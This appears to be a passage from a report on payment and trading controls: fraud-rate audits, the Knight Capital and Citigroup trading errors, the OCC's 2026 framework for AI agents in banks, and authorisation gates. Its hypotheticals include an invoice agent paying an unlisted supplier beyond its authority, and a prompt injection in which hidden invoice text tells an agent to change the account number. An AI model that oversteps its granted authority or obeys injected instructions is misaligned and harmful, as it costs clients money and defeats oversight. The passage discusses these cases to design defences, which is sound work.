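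A provider that uses the EU exemption must have its methodology, model and reported fraud rates audited at least once a year by someone independent of its operations. An external auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that. The fraud rate depends on the authentication, score, threshold and limits together, so the audit comes closer to testing the whole gate than model validation does.

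However, a provider can lower its fraud rate by declining more payments, including genuine ones, and the exemption sets no limit on how many genuine payments it declines. If the provider with €130,000 of fraud stopped every payment to a new payee, it might well get back under 0.06%, but its customers could not pay a new supplier or landlord. Auditors would also need to check the share of payments declined and the provider's best estimate of how many of those were genuine.

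### The deceived customer

Suppose a fraudster emails the wholesaler's clerk, poses as a regular supplier and asks for the next payment to go to a new account. The clerk logs in from the usual computer, passes strong authentication and approves £18,400 to the account on the screen. The authentication code matches the amount and the payee, and the payment is within the clerk's mandate. The fraud score may rise because the account is new, but honest suppliers change banks too. If the bank phones to ask about the payment, the clerk will confirm it, believing it is genuine.

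The bank does not know whether the supplier really changed its account. The clerk could find out by calling the supplier on a number already on file. The bank usually has no such number, so the most it can do is hold the payment and ask the clerk to make that call.

The rules on refunds cover only some victims. In the UK, banks must refund consumers, very small businesses and small charities up to £85,000 if a fraudster tricks them into making a bank transfer, with some exceptions. The new EU right is narrower and covers consumers who pay because someone posed as their own bank, provided they report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police and were not grossly negligent. A wholesaler with a finance department probably qualifies for neither. Under the April text, an EU bank could still owe it a refund for failing to act on well-founded suspicions. In the UK, the wholesaler would most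 likely bear the loss, and its bank would have little financial reason to set a low threshold for payments like this one.

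## Limits and kill switches in automated trading

Banks choose most of their own payment limits. In securities trading, where a faulty program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices, the law has for more than a decade required automatic checks on orders before they reach the market. The rules specify the kinds of limit a firm must have but let the firm set most of the values.

### The American and European rules

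In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. According to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Large banks typically trade US shares through subsidiaries that the rule covers.

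A broker's controls must be able to stop orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also stop likely mistakes, such as duplicate orders and orders whose price or size is outside a set range. According to SEC staff guidance, the controls must also block trades in securities that the broker or customer may not trade, and keep unauthorised people off the system. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

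The EU's equivalent, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is more specific, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. The chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* lists four checks on orders: a price collar, which blocks orders outside a set price range; a maximum value; a maximum volume, such as a number of shares; and a limit on the number of messages the firm sends. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. They must test an algorithm before releasing or substantially updating it, and assess their own compliance every year.

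ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, confirms that the rules on algorithmic trading cover banks that trade by algorithm. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any part of the order, such as timing, price or quantity, even if a person approves every order before it goes out. An algorithm that only suggests an investment to a trader doesn't count, unless an algorithm then executes the trader's order.

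### One order through the checks

Suppose a trader at a bank wants to buy 400,000 shares at about £5 each, or £2 million in total. The limits in this example are hypothetical.

A trading system has a soft block at £1 million and a hard block at £10 million. When a trader enters a £2 million order, the soft block triggers a warning, which the trader overrides after checking the details. If the trader had typed an extra zero, the hard block would have cancelled the £20 million order.

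A bank can set a soft block close to the size of an ordinary order, because a false alarm delays the trader by only a few seconds. It has to set a hard block above the largest genuine order it expects, or it will stop legitimate trades. If the soft block is £1 million and the hard block is £10 million, the bank depends on the trader reading the warning when an order falls between them. According to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks.

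The system then checks the trading desk's capital limit of £15 million. The desk already holds £9 million of shares and has another £5 million of unfilled buy orders, so the new £2 million order would bring the total to £16 million if every order were filled. The system should reject the new order. A system that counted only the shares already held would calculate £11 million and let the order through.

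If the desk cancels some of its other orders, the trader can try again. An algorithm then splits the £2 million "parent" order into 200 "child" orders of 2,000 shares and sends them out over the day, so that the purchase doesn't push up the price too quickly. The bank checks each child order before it leaves. With a price collar of 5% around £5, for example, a child order can go out at a price between £4.75 and £5.25, but not at £50.

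The bank also has to check that the child orders total no more than 400,000 shares. Without that check, an algorithm could keep buying indefinitely even if every child order was small and correctly priced.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lacked such a check on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the fault was in the router, the program that split parent orders into child orders and sent those to the market.

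The router ran on eight servers. In late July a technician installed new code on seven but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function originally used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the function on. When customers' orders arrived with this setting, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old function and sent child orders without stopping.

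From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

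Knight had checks before the router, but they didn't stop the 212 customer orders because those orders were genuine. No adequate check compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight's price limit didn't apply to the customer orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to any control that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when volumes were high.

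Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router. Its technology staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made things worse, because the old function then started on those servers too.

Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls the year before, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked. They had not considered what would happen if the router failed, and a review of that kind can't reveal a missing control. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

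### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup's London trading arm had many more controls than Knight, and they stopped most of a mistaken order. On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. At 08:54 the trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of their value. According to the FCA, this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

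The trader did check the total, which the system calculated by multiplying the number of units by the index price. But a data feed was down, and the system had replaced the missing price with −1, so the total appeared as −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which stopped any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Most came from soft blocks, including one for single orders above $50 million. Another soft block applied to baskets above $100 million, but its warning couldn't show the basket's value because of the missing data. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without reading the whole list. A final confirmation box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

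The remaining orders went to an algorithm that spreads trades over the day in proportion to market volume. Other controls rejected some orders at this stage and suspended many more after they had started to trade.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected part | 7 | $7 billion |
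| Later controls suspended part | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount, by the time the trader cancelled everything at 09:10:30. One index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA a further £33.9 million.

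The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped every order. Citigroup added it there eleven days after the incident. It also cut the hard block on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

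The $4 billion limit would prevent another mistake of this size, but it is still about 69 times the basket the trader meant to sell. A trader who entered $580 million instead of $58 million would be well under the limit. The soft block at $100 million should produce a warning, so the outcome could again depend on whether the trader read it. Fewer and clearer warnings would probably help more with an error of that size than another hard block.

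Monitoring staff also missed the error. The team that usually watched these trades had handed over to another desk at 08:48 because of planned leave. The algorithmic system sent that desk 284 alerts about large orders within a few seconds, but the desk didn't escalate them. As the market fell, its staff called other desks and checked the news to find out why. A second monitoring team's system filtered out all but eight of those alerts, and the team sent its first email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

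### Kill switches

The Citigroup trader suspected a problem at 09:07, when another system showed the wrong market exposure, and then needed several attempts to cancel the basket. A kill switch helps only if a person or an automatic trigger recognises the problem and the switch works quickly. In its supervisory statement on algorithmic trading, SS5/18, the PRA (2018) therefore expects banks to have manual and automatic kill switches and to test them regularly, including for speed. Only a person should be able to restart trading.

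Knight already had controls that automatically shut down some strategies in one of its trading groups when losses passed a limit. Its router didn't have the same protection.

Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. If Knight had stopped its router after ten minutes, it would still have built up about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming they grew steadily. Stopping an algorithm can also create a new risk. If it buys shares and then sells futures to protect the bank against a fall in their price, a kill switch triggered between the two steps would leave the bank unprotected. The European Commission requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and the PRA expects banks to decide beforehand what will happen to outstanding orders.

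### Who may change a limit

The American rule requires the limits to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Otherwise a customer who reached a credit limit could raise it. Under a narrow exception, the National Law Review explains, a broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker-dealer, if the client is better placed to carry them out and isn't trading for itself. Brokers may use software from independent vendors.

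In the EU, a firm that buys an algorithm from a vendor is still solely responsible for following the rules. ESMA wants the contract to let the firm suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent.

The PRA expects banks to keep one inventory of trading algorithms and another of the controls on them. The entry for each control should state its current setting, its owner, who may change it and which values they can choose without further authorisation. A £10 million order limit therefore needs an entry and an owner even though it isn't a model. American model-risk guidance would not require this.

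Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price moved by a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020 the desk responsible raised the setting from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed the setting again until after the incident more than two years later, in which the control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. According to the FCA, a 5% setting would have suspended more. An inventory entry with a review date might have prompted someone to lower the setting once markets calmed down.

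The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) suggests that ownership of controls is still a weak point. The review covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and are not banks. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, and many ran them on an internal server that orders could not bypass. But some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had asked two of the firms for attestations (formal assurances to the regulator) to make sure they improved.

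### Testing algorithms and validating their models

Many trading algorithms contain models. An algorithm that buys 400,000 shares over a day needs a forecast of when others will trade. If the forecast puts 10% of the day's volume in the first hour, the algorithm might send 20 of its 200 child orders then. The forecast is a quantitative estimate from data, so it can fall under model-risk guidance. Validators would compare the forecasts with actual volumes, including on unusual days.

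Even with an accurate forecast, the algorithm could trade past 400,000 shares if its software is faulty. The PRA expects a competent team that did not write the code to test it before release. The trading desk, risk management and other control functions must each sign off the risks that concern them. The bank should retest the algorithm and its limits periodically, and shouldn't split a large change into several small ones to get an easier review.

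Banks commonly have model-risk staff validate the forecasts and other estimates, while technology and electronic-trading risk teams test the software and the limits. This division makes sense because the two jobs need different skills, but each group needs to know what the other has left out. Better forecasts would not have prevented either incident, because Knight's router had lost a counter and the Citigroup algorithm worked as the firm expected on an order that should never have reached it.

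SR 26-2 excludes AI agents, but the trading rules still apply when an agent chooses the trades. A broker that used one would have to check its orders under the Market Access Rule.

In the FCA's review, most firms tested their own algorithms in simulated markets, some using periods of past market stress. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how those algorithms had been developed.

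### Limits and policy drift

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* argues that limits constrain what a system may do but do not reveal drift in its policy, which is the way it turns what it observes into actions. If a firm keeps retraining a system, its policy can gradually move away from the one the firm approved.

Limits on order size and total holdings can miss a change in an algorithm's strategy. Suppose a bank approves an algorithm that trades shares for small profits and normally sells everything by the end of the day. The bank retrains it every month, and after half a year it has started buying falling shares and keeping them overnight. If every order is below £1 million and the total stays below £15 million, the bank could be running a strategy that nobody approved without breaching any limit.

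Regulators partly address this through their rules on testing. ESMA lists retraining among the changes that should make a firm consider new tests, and warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, a bank that retests only when the algorithm's average position grows by more than 10% in a month would not retest if the position grew by 8% a month, even though it would be 59% larger after six months. If the bank instead compared each version with the last one it had tested, it would retest in the second month, when the growth reached almost 17%. It would still detect only changes in the quantity it measured.

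Limits are useful because they work even when nobody knows what is wrong. Knight's staff could not identify the fault while it was happening, but a capital limit connected to the router would have stopped the orders anyway. An algorithm that can hold at most £15 million of shares can't lose more than £15 million on them at once, however far its policy has drifted. It could still lose smaller amounts every day, so the bank would also need a limit on losses over longer periods.

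*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* proposes monitoring drift by measuring how strongly an algorithm's decisions respond to costs. For example, an algorithm might originally buy 1,000 shares when trading costs 1p a share and 200 when it costs 3p, with the two costs equally common. After several rounds of retraining, it buys 700 and 500. It still buys 600 on average and never exceeds a limit of 1,000, but its purchases now depend much less on cost. The covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together, has shrunk from −400 to −100. A firm can calculate this from its records of costs and decisions, or more exactly by rerunning the algorithm's decision step. Neither method requires access to the model's weights, so both would suit algorithms from vendors.

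The proposal demonstrates the monitor only on synthetic data. The monitor could also miss drift that leaves an algorithm's response to costs unchanged, such as a move into riskier shares with similar trading costs. If the market changed, the covariance could move even though the policy had not, so someone would still have to investigate each alarm before deciding whether to stop the algorithm.

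## What bank supervisors ask about the actions of AI agents

Computers first gave traders information, then helped them trade, and finally traded on their behalf. In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, expected banks' use of AI to follow the same path. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he warned that the risks of weak controls rise steeply at each stage and wanted banks to settle controls and accountability before moving to the next one.

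On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing systems in that last stage. It announced the framework in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), which takes its title from the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, introduced by an executive order. The name covers ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems. The OCC (2026) wrote the framework with the help of AI, had a person review and approve it, and expects to update it regularly.

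### What examiners can do with it

The OCC's framework applies to examinations of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). It creates no duties for these institutions. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

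Examiners can issue a bank a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal criticism that identifies a problem the bank must correct. Under the OCC's rule on guidance, they may not issue one for "non-compliance" with supervisory guidance, but they may cite guidance for examples of sound practice. New standards for MRAs took effect two days before the framework came out. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that an MRA now requires either an actual violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. A practice can meet those criteria before anyone loses money, but the possibility of a future violation alone is not enough.

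Suppose an examiner finds that the wholesaler's invoice-paying agent has the access rights of the whole finance department but has so far paid only approved suppliers. The examiner can raise the concern, but whether it justifies an MRA would depend on how much financial risk the excessive access creates for the bank. One client's agent probably creates too little. If the bank had set up agents for 5,000 clients in the same way, the examiner would have a much stronger case for one.

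### Six pillars and sixteen components

The OCC divides the framework into sixteen components grouped under six pillars. Most of the components are areas of control that banks already have, and human oversight and cybersecurity each appear twice.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may carry out | Defined purpose and permitted use |
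| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What could prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human oversight (in or on the loop); cybersecurity; privacy; data governance; compliance; model-risk management |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human oversight (in or on the loop); performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
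| Resilience | How the bank contains and repairs failures while critical services continue | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent sends a wrong payment, that is an operational risk, and if a chatbot misstates an interest rate, that is a compliance risk. Banks also don't need a separate risk appetite for AI (a statement of how much risk the board will accept), though they may write one. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists an AI risk appetite among the governance measures that a board and senior management may establish.

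This arrangement saves banks from building a second risk department, but it can hide a cause that several problems share. If a payment agent, a chatbot and a tool for closing money-laundering alerts all run on the same vendor's language model, one bad update could appear as three modest problems in three separate reports. The OCC does not require banks to add up their AI risk, but according to Morrison Foerster, it suggests that internal reports may cover concentrations. Listing every use that depends on the same vendor would be an easy way to start.

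### Consequences before sophistication

The framework's main principle is that controls may need to be stronger when an agent's failure or misuse would do more harm. The OCC suggests classifying a system by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to it and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

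This is a change of emphasis from the April guidance, SR 26-2, under which a system must be "complex" to count as a model. A ten-line program that pays every invoice in a folder on its due date estimates nothing, so a model validator would have no reason to look at it, even though anyone who can put a false invoice in the folder can take the company's money.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors the OCC uses to sort systems into tiers: decision consequences, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Explainability is whether someone can trace an output to a reason. It matters legally in lending because US lenders must tell applicants why they were rejected. Provenance is where the system came from, such as an outside vendor.

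The invoice agent would score badly on most of these factors. Its decisions move money, the bank may be unable to recover a payment, and each error can cost up to £25,000. Nobody reviews the payments individually, the agent handles account details, and its language model probably comes from a vendor. It does best on explainability, because an investigator can at least compare the payment with the invoice.

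Crowell & Moring sets out the four tiers and the OCC's examples, which are illustrations and do not bind anyone:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with some or full autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds; market access |
| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision; a person monitors it; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers; handling of money-laundering alerts; coding help that changes internal code or data access |
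| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
| 4: Low | No access to customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | Internal productivity tools; general coding help; general questions from employees |

An agent that releases fraud holds is in Tier 1 even though it never starts a payment, because its mistakes let stolen money leave the bank. Coding assistants are in both Tier 2 and Tier 4 because the same product can belong in either, depending on whether it can change the bank's internal code or on who can access its data. A bank therefore can't classify a tool by its name, and it has to reassess the tool's tier whenever someone gives it new access.

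A payment agent is harder to assign to a tier when a clerk must approve every payment. Mandatory approval and reversibility are both features of Tier 3, but an approved payment is hard to reverse. One could argue that the agent still fits Tier 3 because it only drafts payments, which the clerk can delete. That argument holds if the clerk checks the drafts, but if the clerk approves every draft without checking it, the agent is effectively autonomous and belongs in Tier 1.

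The OCC leaves such cases to judgement. It prescribes no scoring formula and attaches no fixed controls to any tier, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

### Reasonable actions outside the approved purpose

The first component is the purpose statement, which records what the bank has approved a system to do. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's suggestion that a bank could state the limits "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". The statement may also specify who can use the system, which data it can reach, and which actions it can take alone and which need approval. An agent approved for internal research may need another review before customers use it.

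"Helps clients manage supplier payments" is too general a description for any test to show that an agent had gone beyond it. A testable version would specify that the agent pays invoices of up to £25,000 from one account to suppliers on the approved list, may not edit that list, and must ask the clerk about any invoice more than twice the supplier's previous largest. Testers could then submit an invoice for £25,001, one from an unlisted supplier and one for ten times the usual amount, and check how the agent responds.

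The OCC adds that anything an agent does beyond its approved purpose may count as a "control failure", even if the result looks reasonable. The agent's £31,000 payment to an unlisted supplier is an example. The wholesaler may have owed the money, and the agent read the invoice correctly, but it exceeded its authority in two ways.

It makes sense to count an agent's breach of authority as a failure even when it causes no loss, because it shows that nothing stopped the agent. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments in a quarter, and 12 go to unlisted suppliers who happen to be honest. A bank that counts only losses would miss these breaches. Counting them lets the bank close the gap before a dishonest supplier finds it. This requires comparing what the agent did with what it was allowed to do, so Crowell & Moring recommends considering whether the agent's logs support that comparison.

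Checking whether an agent stayed within its stated purpose may not catch the misread invoice. The tenfold overpayment broke none of the agent's limits, so the agent stayed within its purpose unless the statement included something like the rule about unusually large invoices. Otherwise, examiners would have to catch the error under testing or performance monitoring.

### Tests for meaningful human oversight

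The OCC generally uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean that a person reviews and approves an action before the system carries it out. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster reports that the choice between them may depend on the system's autonomy and on the consequences, reversibility and number of its actions.

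Human approval and monitoring can both be formally in place without being effective. According to Greenberg Traurig's summary, reviewers may need to understand the work, see the relevant information, have enough time for each case and have the power to change or stop an action. Large volumes of approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to act, can undermine the control. Crowell & Moring quotes the OCC's warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click".

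These conditions give examiners specific things to check. If one clerk approves 600 agent payments in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, each gets 45 seconds, which is hardly enough to open the invoice and find the purchase order. The clerk also needs access to the purchase orders and must be free to reject a payment without first asking the manager who wanted it sent. For monitoring, examiners can compare how fast the agent acts with how fast the employee reacts. If an agent sends a payment every two seconds and the employee takes a minute to react to an alert, about 30 more payments go out in the meantime, so the employee can limit the damage but can't review individual payments.

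A bank that relies on human review to put a system in a lower tier may also need evidence that the review takes place. Crowell & Moring suggests that records of approvals and interventions could help. A year of records with no rejections could mean that the agent is excellent or that nobody is reading its drafts, and an examiner would want to know which. The bank could test this by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the review queue.

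### Agents that keep running while doing harm

Banks' technology teams are used to systems that fail by stopping, but an AI agent can fail while appearing to work normally, answering every request on time and sending the wrong payments. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists the safeguards the OCC has in mind, including restricted permissions, rate limits, fallback procedures and circuit breakers, which suspend a system automatically when something looks wrong. Greenberg Traurig adds kill switches and procedures for compensating customers.

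A rate limit is useful even if nobody understands the fault. If the invoice agent can make at most 50 payments an hour and the bank takes three hours to notice a problem, no more than 150 payments can be wrong. At £25,000 each, though, those payments could total £3.75 million, so the bank would probably also want a limit on the total value per day.

After a bank stops an agent, it still has to correct the agent's past errors. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that after a "misfire" a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each customer and have someone independently verify that the work is complete. Complaints are a poor guide to who was affected. If the agent had misplaced decimal points in both directions, underpaid suppliers would complain within days, but overpaid ones might not report the error.

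Morrison Foerster says performance monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For example, an agent that gets 99.95% of 10,000 monthly payments right gets five wrong, and the average doesn't show whether those five involved £50 or £25,000.

Attackers can also make an agent misbehave through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. For example, white text on an invoice might tell the agent to use a different account number. The OCC suggests that banks may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, the set of points an attacker can exploit. If an agent can't edit the supplier list, hidden text can't make it add a fraudster. The OCC had already reported in the spring that AI was making attacks on banks faster and easier to mount, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged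 Sword To Banks* (2026).

### Vendors and customers' own agents

A bank generally remains accountable for an agent it outsources. Greenberg Traurig notes that this extends to fourth parties, such as a company whose language model is built into a vendor's product but which has no contract with the bank. The framework also covers vendors who change a model or add AI to an existing product without the bank noticing. Possible remedies include advance notice of material changes and a right to test, restrict or terminate the service. Small banks may find these hard to negotiate, since large technology companies have little reason to give them special terms.

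The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest writing the purpose statement into the vendor's contract as a delegation of authority. A customer-service agent might be allowed to answer account questions but not to waive fees or issue refunds. They want vendors to report every action outside that authority, even if only the serious ones lead to compensation. This advice matches the OCC's view that a harmless breach is still a failure, but the OCC does not require it.

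Customers' agents are harder for a bank to manage, because the bank neither chose nor configured them. Crowell & Moring recommends that banks work out how to identify these agents, establish what authority they have, limit their transactions and revoke their access. Some banks restrict agents that log in with a customer's password.

The OCC framework doesn't settle disputes over whether a customer authorised one of these payments. Regulation E, a US rule, limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers. Suppose a customer tells an agent to book a flight for at most $300 and it pays $900. Crowell & Moring argues that giving the agent access does not by itself decide whether the customer authorised the transfer. The answer depends on the instructions, the method of access, who operates the agent and the circumstances. The wholesaler would need a separate analysis, because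 Regulation E protects only consumers.

### How the framework fits with the April guidance

In a footnote, the OCC leaves models that are neither generative nor agentic under SR 26-2, the April guidance, and applies the new framework mainly to generative and agentic systems. The gradient-boosted credit score and the conventional fraud score therefore stay under SR 26-2, while the framework covers the chatbot, the invoice agent and a language model that closes money-laundering alerts.

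The boundary is less clear than the footnote implies. The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, but many banks make those decisions with conventional models that remain under the April guidance. The OCC's example of a rules-based agent is also hard to classify, because the April guidance excludes simple deterministic software and many people wouldn't call such software AI. Still, the example suggests that examiners can review a simple program if it can move money, which would close part of the gap left by excluding rules-based software.

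The framework's model-risk component brings back some model-risk principles. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC considers certain principles "instructive" for these systems, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work depending on how quickly a system changes and how much its answers vary. Steptoe notes that validating a system once may not be enough. Greenberg Traurig mentions testing with red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and using one language model to judge another's output.

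Both texts are relevant to an invoice agent that uses a fraud score. Validators would test the score under the April guidance, and examiners might ask about the agent under the November framework. Neither text clearly makes anyone responsible for testing the score and the agent together, for example by checking what the agent does when the score doesn't arrive.

### The questions examiners were already asking

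Examiners began asking banks about AI before the framework was in place. CNA reported that by June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about matters such as vendors and kill switches. According to Crowell & Moring, Reuters reported in October that all three federal banking agencies, now including the FDIC, were asking about AI controls.

All of those June topics appear in the November framework, so the OCC seems to have written down and organised questions that examiners were already using. Banks can now read these questions, which in June they had to learn from each other or from press reports with unnamed sources. But only the OCC has published its version, so a state-chartered bank under the Federal Reserve may get similar questions without knowing how closely its examiners follow the OCC's list.

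### State supervisors, the FSB, Singapore and the EU

State-chartered banks also have state examiners, who received a framework first. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' national organisation, released its AI Supervisory Framework in September 2026, which Steptoe describes as a risk-based approach to assessing institutions' use of AI. New York's financial regulator had said in a May advisory that secure programming may include extra testing and human oversight of AI-written code before a bank uses it. This fits the OCC's decision to place some coding tools in Tier 2.

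The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies but can't make binding rules, consulted on sound practices for AI in June 2026. In its response, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) asked that the FSB's final report encourage the three lines of defence to assess each material or high-risk use in turn. The owner would set out the system's boundary, controls and remaining risk. An independent function would then challenge the risk classification, test plan and thresholds. The process would end in a documented conclusion about that deployment, and an accountable person would decide whether to start or continue using it. AIUC insures AI, so it has a commercial interest in formal assurance. Its focus on the deployment is still sensible, since a language model that is harmless in a drafting tool can be dangerous in a payment agent.

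Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 that would cover all financial institutions and include generative AI and agents. Institutions would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. A system could therefore get a higher rating for its complexity alone, whereas complexity has less weight under the OCC's principle.

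Unlike all of these, the EU's AI Act is binding law, and it classifies systems by their use. It treats AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk, but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. The EU postponed these requirements in 2026, and they will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

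The EU AI Act protects people's access to credit, so it helps little with payments. A model that scores personal loans is high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision, because the Act's exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile individuals. An agent that pays a company's invoices is not on the high-risk list, and neither is a model that scores loans to companies. The OCC's examples nearly reverse this order, putting the autonomous payment agent in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. A bank that operates in both the EU and the US could therefore comply with the Act while giving very little thought to what its agents can do with money.

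### Whether non-binding texts leave banks unsure

After the April guidance, American Banker complained that bankers had to work out how to handle agentic AI by themselves, and added that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover for lawsuits over generative AI. The November framework addresses part of that complaint by showing banks what the OCC considers important.

Law firms have written much of the published reaction since then. Although the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, Greenberg Traurig suggests that regulated firms pay close attention to it when they design their compliance programmes. Steptoe advises banks to be ready to show that their existing controls work, and another National Law Review article recommends AI-specific plans for reporting and responding to incidents. Law firms earn money from this work, but a cautious bank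 would probably do much of it anyway, since its examiners will have read the framework.

The OCC has good reasons to avoid firm rules. Agents are changing quickly, and a small bank that uses AI to summarise documents does not need the same controls as a large bank that uses payment agents. The new limits on MRAs also protect banks from examiners who might treat a list of suggestions as a checklist.

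Still, the complaint is partly justified for Tier 1 systems. A bank can correctly classify its payment agent as critical and still not know whether a daily limit and a kill switch are enough, or whether a person has to approve every payment. The American and European trading rules show that supervisors could require specific controls without setting the limits themselves. A similar rule for payment agents could require a value limit, a list of permitted actions and a tested way to stop the agent, while letting the bank and its client choose the amount, such as £25,000.

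## Authorising each action of an AI agent

A bank can state an agent's limits in its prompt or enforce them in separate software. If the invoice agent's prompt prohibits payments over £10,000, the language model will usually comply, but the bank is relying on the same model that misplaced a decimal point. In the stricter design, the model can only propose payments, and an authorisation gate outside the model approves or blocks each one.

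### Separating the proposal from the permission

The language model reads an invoice and fills in a request to pay, say, £6,200 to a named supplier. It cannot make the payment itself because it lacks the credentials for the payment system. The request goes to the gate, which is ordinary code that checks it against rules the bank and its client set beforehand. If the rules allow the payment, another program sends it.

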